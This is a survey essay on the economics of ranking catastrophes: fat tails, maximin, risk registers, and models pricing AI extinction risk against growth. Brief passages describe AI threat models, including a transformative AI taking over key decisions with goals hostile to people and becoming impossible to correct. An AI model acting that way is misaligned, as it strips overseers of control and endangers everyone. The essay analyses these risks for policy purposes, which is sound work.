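Every method so far produces one number for each catastrophe. Some critics doubt that this number exists for the worst dangers, and others think governments should not rely on it even when it does.

### Expected losses without a limit

The best-known objection comes from the "dismal theorem" in Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Weitzman proved that the usual welfare formula can give an infinite expected loss simply because nobody knows how bad things could get, even if nobody assumes a definite chance of losing all consumption.

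His argument starts with a bell curve for the future growth of consumption. If economists knew how wide the curve was, they would give terrible outcomes such low probabilities that the expected cost would be finite. But they have to estimate the width from limited evidence, and the true curve may be wider than their estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a "fat tail", where the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. More evidence makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough to keep the expected cost finite.

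*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simple example in which T degrees of warming leaves people with 1/(1 + T) of their normal consumption, so 10 degrees leaves them with about 9%. It then compares two probability curves for warming, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5 degrees. The chance of at least 20 degrees is about 1 in 22,000 on the thin-tailed curve and 1.7% on the fat-tailed curve.

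At η = 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable. On the fat-tailed curve, each further halving is only about 2.5 times less likely than the one before, so it adds more to the expected value of an extra unit, and the total grows without limit. On the thin-tailed curve, the total levels off at 13 times the normal value.

Unlimited expected losses are a serious problem for a ranking. If one catastrophe has an unlimited expected loss, society would give up almost everything to avert it, and any danger with a limited expected loss would rank below it. If two catastrophes have unlimited expected losses, averting only one still leaves expected welfare at minus infinity. The calculation then can't show which is worse, or even that averting one is better than doing nothing.

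Weitzman didn't think society should spend 100% of its consumption on the climate. In a later symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. He thought that cost-benefit studies of climate change looked much more exact than they were, and that analysts should admit how much the results depend on guesses about the worst cases.

### Why Weitzman put climate first

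Weitzman knew his theorem might also apply to other dangers. He listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation, and accepted that each might deserve its own analysis. But he felt that climate change was far more critical than any of them, though he admitted this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

He compared the dangers by asking how much theory and past experience limit the worst case. They limit it tightly for asteroids, because astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions. For genetically modified crops, he argued that natural selection has already acted on countless mutations, so an artificial gene is unlikely to overrun wild plants. But the planet may never have gone through such a rapid release of greenhouse gases before.

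Weitzman put the chance of more than 20 degrees of warming at about 1% over roughly two centuries. He said this was around 10,000 times the chance, over the same period, of an asteroid strike of the kind that happens once in 100 million years, although these figures give 5,000. He also considered whether people would have time to correct a mistake. Climate change develops more slowly than a biotechnology disaster might, but the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions, so a late correction may not help much.

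Besides climate change, Weitzman discussed only genetically modified crops and asteroids in any detail. His reasons for worrying about climate seem to apply at least as well to advanced AI, since there are no past cases to learn from and no well-tested theory for estimating how bad the damage could get. Engineered pandemics are an intermediate case, because natural pandemics offer some guidance. His approach can therefore sort dangers by how little we know about their worst cases, but it doesn't put a reliable number on any of them.

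The 1% figure is also doubtful. Weitzman started with 22 studies of how much the world would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and averaged their upper limits. He then raised the result to allow for gases escaping from thawing soils. In a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, the climate economist William Nordhaus objects that partly independent studies provide more information together than each does alone, so their combined upper limit should be lower than the average of the separate limits.

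Nordhaus used 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world by at most about 12 degrees. Weitzman had already argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do, so the loss is still practically unlimited. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't justify the comparison with asteroids, which used a probability of 20 degrees of warming.

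### The ranking depends on the limit

Weitzman removed the infinities himself by putting a finite value on reducing the risk of society's destruction, similar to the value of a statistical life. But he pointed out that nobody knows what that value should be.

In one of his examples, η is 2 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If the price is 1,000 times consumption, society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the risk. If the price is 100 times consumption, which is closer to Weitzman's figure for an individual life, it would give up 33%. Society would give up 50% to avoid a catastrophe that is certain to halve everybody's consumption, so the choice of price determines which of the two dangers ranks as worse.

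Pindyck argues that an extra unit of consumption should be very valuable, but not infinitely so, when consumption is close to zero. He therefore prefers to assume that its value stops rising once people are poor enough. Under this assumption, he shows that a thin-tailed danger can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

In the next table, his two probability curves represent two separate dangers. For each danger, the table gives the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to a value of 1 in normal times. This expected value determines how much a small reduction in the danger is worth.

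| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin-tailed danger | Fat-tailed danger | Greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 | Thin-tailed |
| 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 | Almost equal |
| 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 | Fat-tailed |
| 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 | Fat-tailed |

Pindyck is right that a fat tail doesn't automatically make a danger the most important one. But the table also supports Weitzman's warning that removing the infinity would leave a large number that depends on an arbitrary limit. The ranking of the two dangers reverses when the limit moves from an 83% loss to a 94% loss, and we have almost no evidence about how to value consumption after losses that large.

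Pindyck also argues that a fairly likely, near-existential threat doesn't require a complicated analysis, and that people should do something about it if they can. This works well for one threat, but he notes that society may face too many to afford averting them all.

### How far into the tail to look

Nordhaus suggests a practical way to find out whether the tail matters. For example, officials deciding how close to an earthquake fault people may build could plan first for an earthquake that comes once a century, then for one that comes once in 1,000 years, and so on. If the safe distance stays at about 100 metres, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it levels off slowly, the rare ones matter a lot. If it keeps growing without limit, there is no best policy, which is the situation Weitzman feared.

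Analysts could apply the same check to a ranking by adding rarer and rarer outcomes for each catastrophe and seeing whether the order stops changing. In the table, the order settles once the limit passes about 91%, with the fat-tailed danger ahead, although its lead keeps growing.

Nordhaus then looked for evidence that real disasters have tails fat enough to make expected welfare infinitely bad. In data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He summarised the tail with an exponent, which is lower for fatter tails. Expected welfare becomes infinitely bad when η is at least 1 plus this exponent, which is essentially the same condition Martin and Pindyck place on β.

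Nordhaus took 3 as a reasonable exponent, so η would have to be at least 4. He thought this was higher than people's normal aversion to risk, although some estimates from finance are higher still. Nordhaus's own estimate of the exponent for falls of more than 70% is about 2.4, which lowers the threshold for η to 3.4. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, so the estimate is very uncertain. A country in collapse can also get help from abroad, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world collapsed.

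The dismal theorem doesn't include any policies, which matters for ranking. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid too large for anyone to stop. It might make the expected loss infinite, but it would do so whatever the government did, so it shouldn't affect the choice of policy. Two dangers that both look infinitely bad could still be clearly ranked by what a given sum would achieve against each. The problem of infinite expected losses returns only when the spending would change the chance of unlimited losses.

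In the published version of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that there is no universal rule for deciding when cost-benefit analysis applies. In his draft, he nevertheless recommends paying careful attention to extreme events, with examples ranging from financial crises to "robotic enslavement".

### Choosing the least bad worst case

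In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein generally favours cost-benefit analysis when officials can estimate probabilities. When they can't, he thinks it may make sense to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, a rule known as maximin. He would limit this rule to cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it would not cost too much or mean giving up very large gains.

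The rule seems to suit Odysseus's choice between Scylla and Charybdis. Charybdis, a whirlpool, could sink the whole ship, while Scylla, a monster, could kill only some of the crew. He should therefore avoid Charybdis, and he can see this without knowing any probabilities.

Planning for the worst case gives a stranger answer in Martin and Pindyck's example with two dates, where averting either of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. They assumed that both were certain to happen unless averted. If nobody knows how likely they are, the worst case is still that both strike, so following the rule still means averting one.

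Maximin amounts to acting as though the worst will certainly happen. But if each catastrophe has only a 1% chance of happening, averting one is much worse than doing nothing. Expected welfare falls from about −2.02 to −3.09 because people give up more than a third of their consumption to avoid a small risk.

Sunstein's condition about costs would probably prevent this mistake. But deciding whether 35% of consumption is too much requires at least a rough idea of the probability, which is some of the information the rule was supposed to do without. Giving up that much is reasonable if the catastrophe is almost certain, but absurd if its chance is 1%.

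The rule also fails when two dangers have the same worst case. Suppose an engineered pandemic and an AI could each kill everyone, and society can afford to prevent only one. Whichever it chooses, the other could still kill everyone, so the worst case hardly changes. On a strict reading, doing nothing is even slightly better, because people would not have paid for prevention before they died. Expected welfare has the same problem when two losses are both infinite.

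Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, also ignores reductions in probability. A programme that halves the chance of a deadly pandemic leaves the worst case just as bad, so under maximin it doesn't count as an improvement. Most real proposals reduce risks without eliminating them. The rule is more useful when one option removes a much worse outcome than the others at a modest price, but then an expected-welfare calculation would often favour the same option.

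### Risks on a grid

Governments often compare risks without expressing their total harm in money. The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register places 89 risks on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. For each risk, officials imagine a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out extremely unlikely versions of the event. They then estimate how likely that scenario is over the next five years, or the next two for a deliberate attack.

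The likelihood levels run from below 0.2% to above 25%. The highest impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths, or at economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds. A pandemic is at this level, with a likelihood between 5% and 25%. Climate change and AI have no position of their own on the grid, because the government treats them as chronic risks that develop over a long time and make other emergencies more likely or serious. Some of the harm from climate change appears in the entries for heatwaves and floods.

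A grid like this is a poor way to compare catastrophes, though it helps officials prepare for emergencies. Suppose one event has a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 25% chance of killing 500,000. The expected deaths are 50 and 125,000, yet both events could fall in the same box. The grid also makes attacks look less likely relative to other events, because it measures their likelihood over two years instead of five. If the risk is steady, a 20% chance over two years is about a 43% chance over five, which would move the event up a level.

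The "reasonable" worst case also leaves out the extreme outcomes that worried Weitzman most. This is sensible for a hospital planner, who can't prepare for the end of civilisation. But the grid is not evidence that the worst possible pandemic or climate disaster matters no more than the version officials chose.

RAND's assessment for the US government has a wider scope, covering AI, climate change and pandemics as separate subjects. The law that required it, as quoted by the think tank AEI, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction. Neither definition sets a threshold in deaths or money.

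For each danger, RAND discusses the likelihood, the consequences, the causes, the uncertainties and the likely change over the next decade. RAND finds that the overall risk has been rising and will probably continue to rise, but does not expect the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes to increase. The increase must therefore come from some combination of AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. But how fast a danger is growing doesn't show how it ranks, because a small danger can grow quickly and remain smaller than the others.

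AI is especially hard to separate from the other risks. RAND considers how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of governments and infrastructure, and how it might take control away from people. If somebody used AI to design a deadly virus, the deaths could count as an AI catastrophe or as a pandemic. Counting them as both would overstate the total, while counting them only as a pandemic would understate the risk from AI.

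A finance ministry can't decide what to fund from either assessment alone, because a risk's position on a grid doesn't show what prevention would cost or achieve.

### Losses that fall on different people

A moral objection to adding everything up is that most of the models treat society as one average person, so a loss to the poor can disappear into the average. Suppose half the world consumes 10 units each and the other half consumes 1. Catastrophe P halves the consumption of the poor, while catastrophe R cuts the consumption of the rich by a tenth. P lowers average consumption by 4.5% and R lowers it by 9.1%, so R looks worse.

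If we calculate each person's welfare separately, with η = 2, P lowers each poor person's welfare by 1 and R lowers each rich person's by about 0.011, so P is about 90 times as bad as R. This matters in practice because Nordhaus found that severe economic declines happen much more often when the data include developing countries.

Defenders of a common scale can reply that this objection calls for a better calculation, one that gives more weight to losses among the poor and still produces a single figure. But people disagree about the right weights, and some would object whenever large benefits for one group offset the destruction of another. A total alone can't show whether this has happened, so analysts would also have to publish the losses for each group.

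### Budgets already rank risks

The best argument for a single scale is that governments have to divide their money anyway. By Posner's figures, the US spent 500 times as much on defence against bioterrorism as on asteroids. That ratio reflects some view of what each kind of spending is worth, or perhaps just habit and political pressure, though nobody needed to write down a common measure of harm to arrive at it.

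A budget depends on what the money can achieve as well as how officials rank the dangers, so it isn't an exact guide to that ranking. But money spent on one programme can't be spent on another. Officials still have to choose between programmes if they refuse to compare the results, and refusing makes a bad choice harder to notice.

Anyone who thinks an explicit scale sets the value of life too low, or that η should be higher, can change the number and see whether the ranking changes. Even Parson, who found Posner's calculations uneven, thought Posner had made a persuasive case for taking these risks more seriously. A grid also makes some of its judgements visible, but it leaves out those about spending.

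This defence works only if analysts disclose the assumptions that matter. Weitzman complained that the few climate studies to consider uncertainty usually cut off the worst outcomes at an arbitrary point, often without giving a reason. A single estimate from such a study can hide as much as an ordinary budget does. Publishing the ranking at several cut-off points would be more honest, and would let elected officials decide openly when the order depends on the cut-off.

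## Economic models that put a price on AI risk

Posner did not do a cost-benefit analysis of AI, and Martin and Pindyck did not include it among their seven catastrophes. Several economists have since tried to price the danger using the same concepts of risk aversion, discounting and the value of a statistical life. Some ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's potential benefits, while others ask how much to spend on making AI safer.

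### Trading growth against extinction

The best-known model of the trade-off between faster growth from AI and the risk of human extinction is in *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024). Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it also brings a 1% chance that everybody dies. He calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

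Society should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

where the left side is measured in years of consumption. The right side is 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. The left side is about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000. It rises as people get richer, so at some point they have too much to lose and should stop.

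How soon society should stop depends on risk aversion, η. When η is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. This value reaches 10, the threshold for stopping, only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. When η is 2, the value is 7c − 1, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the threshold would be 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never start.

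People with different incomes would also choose differently. At η = 2, someone with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk, while someone with twice the average would not want to run it at all.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. Time preference (less the birth rate) and ordinary mortality are 1% a year each, which makes a discount rate of 2%. At η = 2, welfare is then:

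7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + growth rate)

Welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI and growth of 10%, so developing AI is worth the risk if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350, because the formula caps how good life can get. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in several of Jones's cases.

| η | Growth of 10% | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
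|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

### If AI also lengthens lives

The last column assumes that AI cures enough diseases to cut yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones says that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units".

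Growth contributes very little to the 29%. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the acceptable risk at η = 2 would still be about 26%. But if ordinary medical research would halve mortality anyway, the acceptable risk would fall to about 4%. So the case for a large gamble depends on AI being the only way to extend lives this much, or at least by far the fastest.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With a discount rate close to zero and infinite consumption, Jones finds an acceptable risk of 3.1% at η = 2 if AI doesn't affect mortality, and 91% if it reduces mortality. He holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives also mean a larger population. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population. A utilitarian would accept a 50% chance of extinction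 to achieve that, though many longtermists would probably refuse.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts even more weight on longer lives. He counts only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For example, if people could expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,000 if it was built and they survived, building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 96%.

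That calculation leaves out everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom says in the introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk. A critic in the LessWrong discussion thinks the calculation has almost no relevance to policy but expects people to quote the result as a vague argument for going faster. The reply there is that counting only the living may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out.

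### The option to wait

In Jones's model, the only choices are to adopt AI or never adopt it. He acknowledges that waiting while researchers lower the risk may be better than either. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows pauses for safety work and includes economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. In his version, this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

With Jones's numbers at η = 2, a one-year pause would do little harm. It would leave consumption about 8% lower at every later date, but most of that loss would fall on people who were already much richer than we are. The delay would be as bad as adding about 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk, or 0.6 points if AI would also halve mortality. A one-year pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point would therefore be worthwhile in both cases. In many of his models, Bostrom also recommends reaching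 the brink of superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what society should pay to make it less dangerous. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans faced a roughly 0.3% risk of death and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying away from shops and workplaces. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. Jones treats the comparison cautiously because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

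If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones derives a formula for the best share of income to spend, s:

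s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness, which Parson added to Posner's method, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right side is 1.8%.

The full model assumes a 1% chance that extinction would come in ten years if nobody spends anything to prevent it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With η at 2 and no weight on future generations, Jones's answer is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows how this figure varies.

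| Change to the main case | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

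### A problem with the 15.8%

These shares look much too high, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In the model, that spending would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but income and spending over a ten-year period, so the model in effect counts only one year of spending when people pay for ten. The 1.8% in the simpler formula has the same problem, since it should be 1.8% of one year's GDP, spread over the whole period.

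With the units matched, optimal spending is zero in the main case and would be zero in most of the simulations. Spending 15.8% of GDP is justified only if the risk of extinction is 10%, and spending 8.3% only if it is 5%. Those risks are not far-fetched, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But his claim that large spending is justified even at a 1% risk no longer follows from his model.

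A recommendation of zero is doubtful too, because it depends on Jones's guess about effectiveness. In his model the first dollars do the most good, but even spending 1% of GDP for ten years would remove only about 3% of the risk. This spending would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points to be worthwhile. That means removing about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Nobody has measured what such spending would achieve. But the world spent only an estimated $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, so the first few billion dollars could well be worthwhile even if spending 15.8% of GDP is not.

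### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the danger into stages. The first is the arrival of transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. It might then take over the most important decisions, and it might do so with goals that conflict with human flourishing. Even an AI with good goals could prove impossible to correct if those goals later turned out to be wrong. If the probabilities of these four steps are p₁ to p₄, the chance of doom is:

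p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting every probability to one half gives about 19%. Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know the true figure, so they ask what risk a benevolent planner would tolerate. In their central case, η is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after an AI takeover instead of 1.75%. The planner would then accept only an immediate extinction risk below 0.28%. At η = 1 the limit is 45%, and at η = 2 it is about 1 in 90,000.

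In the central case, the planner would also accept certain doom if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This is the same result as the 0.28%, because at a discount rate of 3%, losing everything after 196 years counts for 0.28% as much as losing everything now.

The limits at η = 1.5 and η = 2 are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on staying alive. They give life a welfare of zero at subsistence, and their results correspond to a subsistence level of roughly a dollar a year. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With a value of 6, their central limit at η = 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 16%, and the one at η = 2 would rise to about 8%. Economists' estimates of the value of a year of life, based on wages and safety purchases, are much closer to 6 than to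 430.

Growiec and Prettner report willingness to pay only for η = 1, where a year of life is worth a more ordinary 11 years of consumption. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, society would give up about 70% or more of its consumption every year, depending on growth and the discount rate. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, it would give up 87.5%. Using a value of life as low as Jones's would reduce that figure only to about 80%. Faster growth raises willingness to pay because extinction would then destroy a richer future.

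Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. It is easy to believe that it should spend more, but the 87.5% is a willingness to pay, so it is only the maximum worth spending. They do not estimate what safety would cost or how much any given programme would achieve.

The following table compares the models.

| Model | Who is counted | What is lost | What prevention costs | Answer |
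|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Everyone alive at each date | All future welfare | The growth and longer lives that AI would bring | At η = 2, accept a risk below 4.9%, or 29% with longer lives |
| Jones, *How Much Should We Spend* | Americans now alive | The rest of their lives | A share of GDP for ten years | 15.8% of GDP at a 1% risk, or nothing with the units matched |
| Growiec and Prettner | An average person at each date, for ever | All future welfare | Faster growth, or a share of consumption for ever | Accept a risk below 0.28% at η = 1.5; pay 87.5% to remove a 10% risk at η = 1 |
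| Bostrom | People now alive | Their remaining years | Deaths that superintelligence might have prevented | High risks are often acceptable |

### Caution can cost growth

Most other catastrophes in a ranking, such as an asteroid strike, have no upside, so preventing them costs only the money spent on defence. Climate change is closer to AI because burning fossil fuels also makes people richer, but Martin and Pindyck could still describe the cost of preventing it as a 4% tax. The cost of giving up AI could be much larger. In Jones's example with growth of 10% and η at 2, it is as bad as a permanent 67% tax on what people would have consumed with AI. Society should still refuse the gamble if the risk is above 4.9%, because living on a third of an enormous income is far better than dying.

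A 67% cost applies only if safety means doing without AI altogether. Researchers might be able to make AI safer without slowing it much, and then the cost would be more like an ordinary tax. Newer models cover the cases between these two. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) measures the cost of safety work in the computing power that developers could have used to advance AI. It assumes that progress on safety depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, so building more data centres doesn't help unless that share rises.

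*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a formula for how much later AI would reach a milestone if developers put a smaller share of their growing resources into research. Under this formula, halving the share delays any milestone by at most the time those resources take to double, which is one year if they double every year.

Other economists question the trade-off between growth and risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth may sometimes lower the total risk, because a richer society can spend more on safety and so gets through the dangerous period sooner. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue instead that building advanced AI in an economy devoted to growth makes catastrophe more likely. They would cap the use of resources and favour AI tools over systems that act on their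 own. If they are right, some of the growth that Jones counts as the reward for taking the risk also adds to that risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones's papers also assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

These models also describe what a sensible society would choose, which may differ from what companies do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed and makes doom more likely if AGI arrives. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A larger safety budget might then achieve less than a merger or a binding agreement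 to slow down, but the spending models cannot show this.

### What the models omit by treating AI alone

None of these models includes the other things society has to pay for. Somebody who had already given up 87.5% of their consumption to be safe from AI would have little left for preventing pandemics, so these figures can't simply go into a table beside those for other dangers. Martin and Pindyck's hurdle is meant to deal with this problem.

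Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, explains how other extinction risks could be added to the model. A constant background risk would work like a slightly higher discount rate, and they expect it to make little difference. But this approach covers only dangers that kill everyone, so it cannot represent catastrophes that leave survivors poorer, which are the main kind of background risk in Martin and Pindyck's work.

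AI risk also overlaps with other entries in a ranking, as it did in RAND's assessment. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones gave two worst cases for AI: a superintelligence that wipes people out, perhaps without malice, and an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands. Posner would have counted the virus as bioterrorism.

AI could also make the other catastrophes more or less likely. Growiec and Prettner note that it might design vaccines or help enforce nuclear disarmament, but it might also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation easier. A small effect of this kind can matter more than all the extra growth. In Jones's model with η at 2 and growth of 10%, the acceptable risk of extinction from AI itself would rise from 4.9% to 9.7% if AI reduced other dangers enough to cut each person's yearly chance of death by 0.1 percentage points. If AI raised the yearly chance of death by the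 same amount instead, the acceptable risk would fall to almost zero.

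## The estimates behind any ranking

Jones described his risk figures for AI as made up, and Martin and Pindyck had no measured probability for their mega-virus. Better evidence now exists for some of these inputs, and it changes several of them substantially. Physicists can calculate how much the planet will warm and historians can count epidemics, but estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have to rely on people's opinions.

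### Climate: less extreme warming, larger losses

In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8 degrees Celsius of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if governments carry out all their pledges. A year earlier, it projected 3.1 degrees under current policies. But UNEP attributes 0.1 degrees of the drop to changes in method, and expects the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1.

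A ranking of catastrophes also needs the chance of much worse warming, which depends largely on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3 degrees, with a 90% chance that the figure is between 2 and 5. That leaves roughly a 5% chance that it is above 5. If it were 5 degrees instead of 3, simple scaling would raise UNEP's 2.8 degrees to about 4.7, though the figure for 2100 would probably be lower because the oceans warm slowly.

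The chance of passing 5 degrees of warming by 2100 under current policies looks well below 5%, unless emissions grow much faster than expected or thawing soils release a lot of greenhouse gas. Martin and Pindyck assumed a 20% chance of a climate catastrophe within 50 or 60 years.

Estimates of the loss from warming have risen. In the 2023 version of DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, 3 degrees of warming costs about 3% of world output and 4.5 degrees costs 7%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, a 2024 working paper by Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig, estimated a far larger loss of 12% for one extra degree, and a later version puts the long-run loss above 20%. Most earlier studies compared a country's hot years with its cool ones, while Bilal and Känzig looked at what happened after years when the whole planet was unusually warm, which bring more extreme weather.

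The world has already warmed by about 1.4 degrees, so current policies would roughly double the warming. The second 1.4 degrees would cost another 2% of output under the DICE formula, or about 17% under Bilal and Känzig's first figure. The higher estimate is close to the average loss that Martin and Pindyck assigned to a climate catastrophe. If it is right, the warming expected under current policies would itself be a catastrophe, with a probability much closer to 1 than to a few per cent. But the estimate is extrapolated from past changes in global temperature that were small and temporary, and applying it to a large, permanent rise requires a big assumption.

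In April 2024, three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, led by Maximilian Kotz, published another high estimate in *Nature*, a 19% loss of world income by mid-century. Critics found errors in the economic data and problems with the method. The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed, and they withdrew the paper in December 2025. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* points out that the central banks' network for climate risk had only just updated its scenarios using the paper.

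Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the corrected version of the retracted *Nature* study gives a smaller loss. The researchers maintain that the damage still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), but no journal had reviewed the new analysis by then. The retraction removes one piece of evidence for large losses but doesn't show that losses will be small.

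The IPCC's 2022 report estimated that holding warming to 2 degrees would cost 1.3% to 2.7% of world output in 2050, before counting any damage avoided. Martin and Pindyck's 4% is therefore on the high side, though actual costs could be higher than the IPCC estimated. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

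The Climate Policy Initiative, a research group, counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance in 2023, or nearly 2% of world output. This isn't the same as a 2% prevention tax, because much of the money buys power stations, cars and buildings that earn a return, and people would have bought many of them in some form anyway.

### Pandemics: one event in 125 years

The tournament's question concerned a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Covid-19 fell well short, killing about 0.3% even by the higher estimates. The influenza of 1918–19 is the only clear case since 1900, which suggests a rate of about 0.8% a year. But a single event is consistent, by the usual statistical test, with any rate from about 0.02% to 4.5% a year.

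A longer record narrows the range. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues used four centuries of epidemics to estimate the yearly chance of another pandemic on the scale of 1918 at between 0.3% and 1.9%. Historical records reveal little about engineered pathogens, so the best figures for those are again opinions. Clancy (2024) gives the tournament's median forecasts in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

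| Pathogen that kills over 1% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered, experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Natural, experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

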